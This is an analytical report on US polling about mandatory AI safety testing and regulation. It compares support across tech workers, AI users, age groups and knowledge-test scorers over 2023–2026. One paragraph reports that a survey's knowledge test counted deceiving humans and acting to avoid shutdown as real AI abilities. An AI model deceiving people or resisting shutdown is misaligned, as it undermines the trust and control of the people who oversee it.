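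The AI Policy Institute's other questions give more reason to doubt that tech workers disliked mandatory testing. Tech workers were more likely than other respondents to support a package of cybersecurity protections, testing, safety protocols and risk management for high-risk models (77% to 73%), SB 1047 as a whole (64% to 58%), and a new state office to oversee developers (71% to 51%). People who object to testing would be unlikely to support the bill and its enforcement office more than other respondents do. The poll is better evidence that tech workers were not hostile to regulation than that they disliked mandatory testing.

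### Tested knowledge and self-rated knowledge

In its autumn 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 adults how much they knew about AI, how often they used it and whether they worked in tech. It also tested their knowledge with 16 questions about what AI could already do. About 24% got at least 12 right, 61% got between 8 and 11, and 15% got 7 or fewer.

Adults under 55 were more likely than older people to say they had a working or advanced knowledge of AI, while over half of those aged 55 and over claimed only a basic understanding. However, the high scorers on the knowledge test were relatively old and well educated: 47% were 55 or over and 53% had been to college. Of the low scorers, 36% were under 35 and 78% had not been to college.

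High scorers also favoured stricter rules. Their most popular approach to advanced AI was to regulate it like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment. Low scorers' top two approaches were heavily regulated development and an immediate pause, and the pharmaceutical approach was not in their top three. The published results rank the approaches within each group but do not give percentages, so it is unclear how much support for testing differed.

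People who used AI every day had a slightly different order of preference, putting software-style regulation first and drug-style regulation, which involves testing, second. Tech workers did the same. Weekly users put drug-style regulation first, while people who had never used AI ranked it below heavy regulation, a pause and software-style regulation.

People more familiar with AI were also more likely to support unrestricted development. Support was 52% among people who worked in AI or machine learning, 46% among those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, and 39% each among tech workers and daily users. It was also 39% among people who scored poorly on the test. Many of these people evidently supported strict regulation as well, so the size of these figures is hard to interpret.

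Two of the AI abilities that the knowledge test counted as real were deceiving humans and acting to avoid being shut down. A person who fears AI is likely to believe it can do these things and so get those questions right without knowing much about the technology. The link between high scores and support for regulation may therefore partly reflect worry about AI.

A more recent survey, conducted by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in June–July 2026, covered AI regulation in general. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 71% said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 70% of light users and 63% of heavy users. The gap between non-users and heavy users is within the margin of error of about nine points. Heavy users seemed more satisfied with current policy, with 29% saying regulation was about right, compared with 15% of non-users. But they did not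 seem more inclined to want fewer rules, as only 6% said the government had done too much, compared with 13% of non-users.

### Young people and early users

Younger people were more likely than older people to use AI in 2023, and AIPI found them less supportive of testing in 2026. However, Ipsos found that AI users were more supportive than non-users. These findings can all be true, because AI users may be more supportive than non-users of the same age even if younger people are less supportive overall.

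Support for testing can be higher among AI users than non-users even if young people are less supportive than older people and more likely to use AI. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of young people and 10% of older people use AI, and that the two age groups are equally large. If support is 65% among young users, 55% among young non-users, 85% among older users and 75% among older non-users, then it is 57% among all young people and 76% among all older people, but 72% among all users and 66% among all non-users. Checking whether this happens in practice would require poll results broken down by age and AI use together.

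People who had already tried a chatbot in 2023 were also probably more curious than average, since most of the public had barely begun to follow the subject. *How Do Americans Feel About Generative AI?* (Jackson, Feldman and Mendez, 2023) reports an Ipsos poll from April of that year in which 20% of adults had used an AI chat or text program in the past month. Adults under 30 were also more optimistic, with 58% expecting AI to be good for ordinary Americans, compared with 42% of people over 65. Early users may have supported the companies' commitments because they wanted a technology they liked to succeed.

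By 2026 AI users were a much broader group and the heaviest users were no longer the youngest adults, so age had become a poor proxy for AI use. Annenberg found that 46% of people aged 30 to 49 had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, compared with 37% of those under 30 and 21% of those aged 65 and over.

The two findings also come from different questions asked three years apart. Ipsos asked about writing companies' existing promises into law, while AIPI asked about testing and review after a long public argument over regulation. Sampling error may explain at least part of the puzzle, since one poll included few users and the other had a doubtful sample of young voters.

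### The growth in AI use

AI use has grown substantially since 2023, though pollsters have measured it differently. In July 2023, 24% of adults who had heard of ChatGPT had used it, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 131 Internet Topline* (2023). *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports that 52% of adults used AI language models by early 2025. That September, 59% had asked a chatbot a question in the past month, according to Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025). Annenberg found that 79% had used or interacted with AI in the month before its summer 2026 survey, a broader measure that could include AI built into other products.

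The share of adults who described themselves as very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI also rose, from 60% in 2025 to 68% in June 2026, according to Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026). Trust in AI was low and largely unchanged.

Support for testing changed little over the same period, which rules out a very large effect of familiarity, though not a moderate one, unless something else cancelled it out. If using AI raised support by 11 points, the size of the Ipsos gap on a law, growth in monthly use from 15–20% in 2023 to 59–79% would have raised national support by about four to seven points. AIPI's closest comparison shows a six-point rise between 2023 and 2026, but the question wording and the source of respondents also changed.

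Using AI could also moderately reduce support for mandatory testing. People who started using AI after 2023 may have become more relaxed about it, while news of security incidents may have made everyone more cautious. National results cannot separate these effects. A panel survey could better separate them by asking the same people about testing before and after they began using AI, and comparing them with people who still did not use it.
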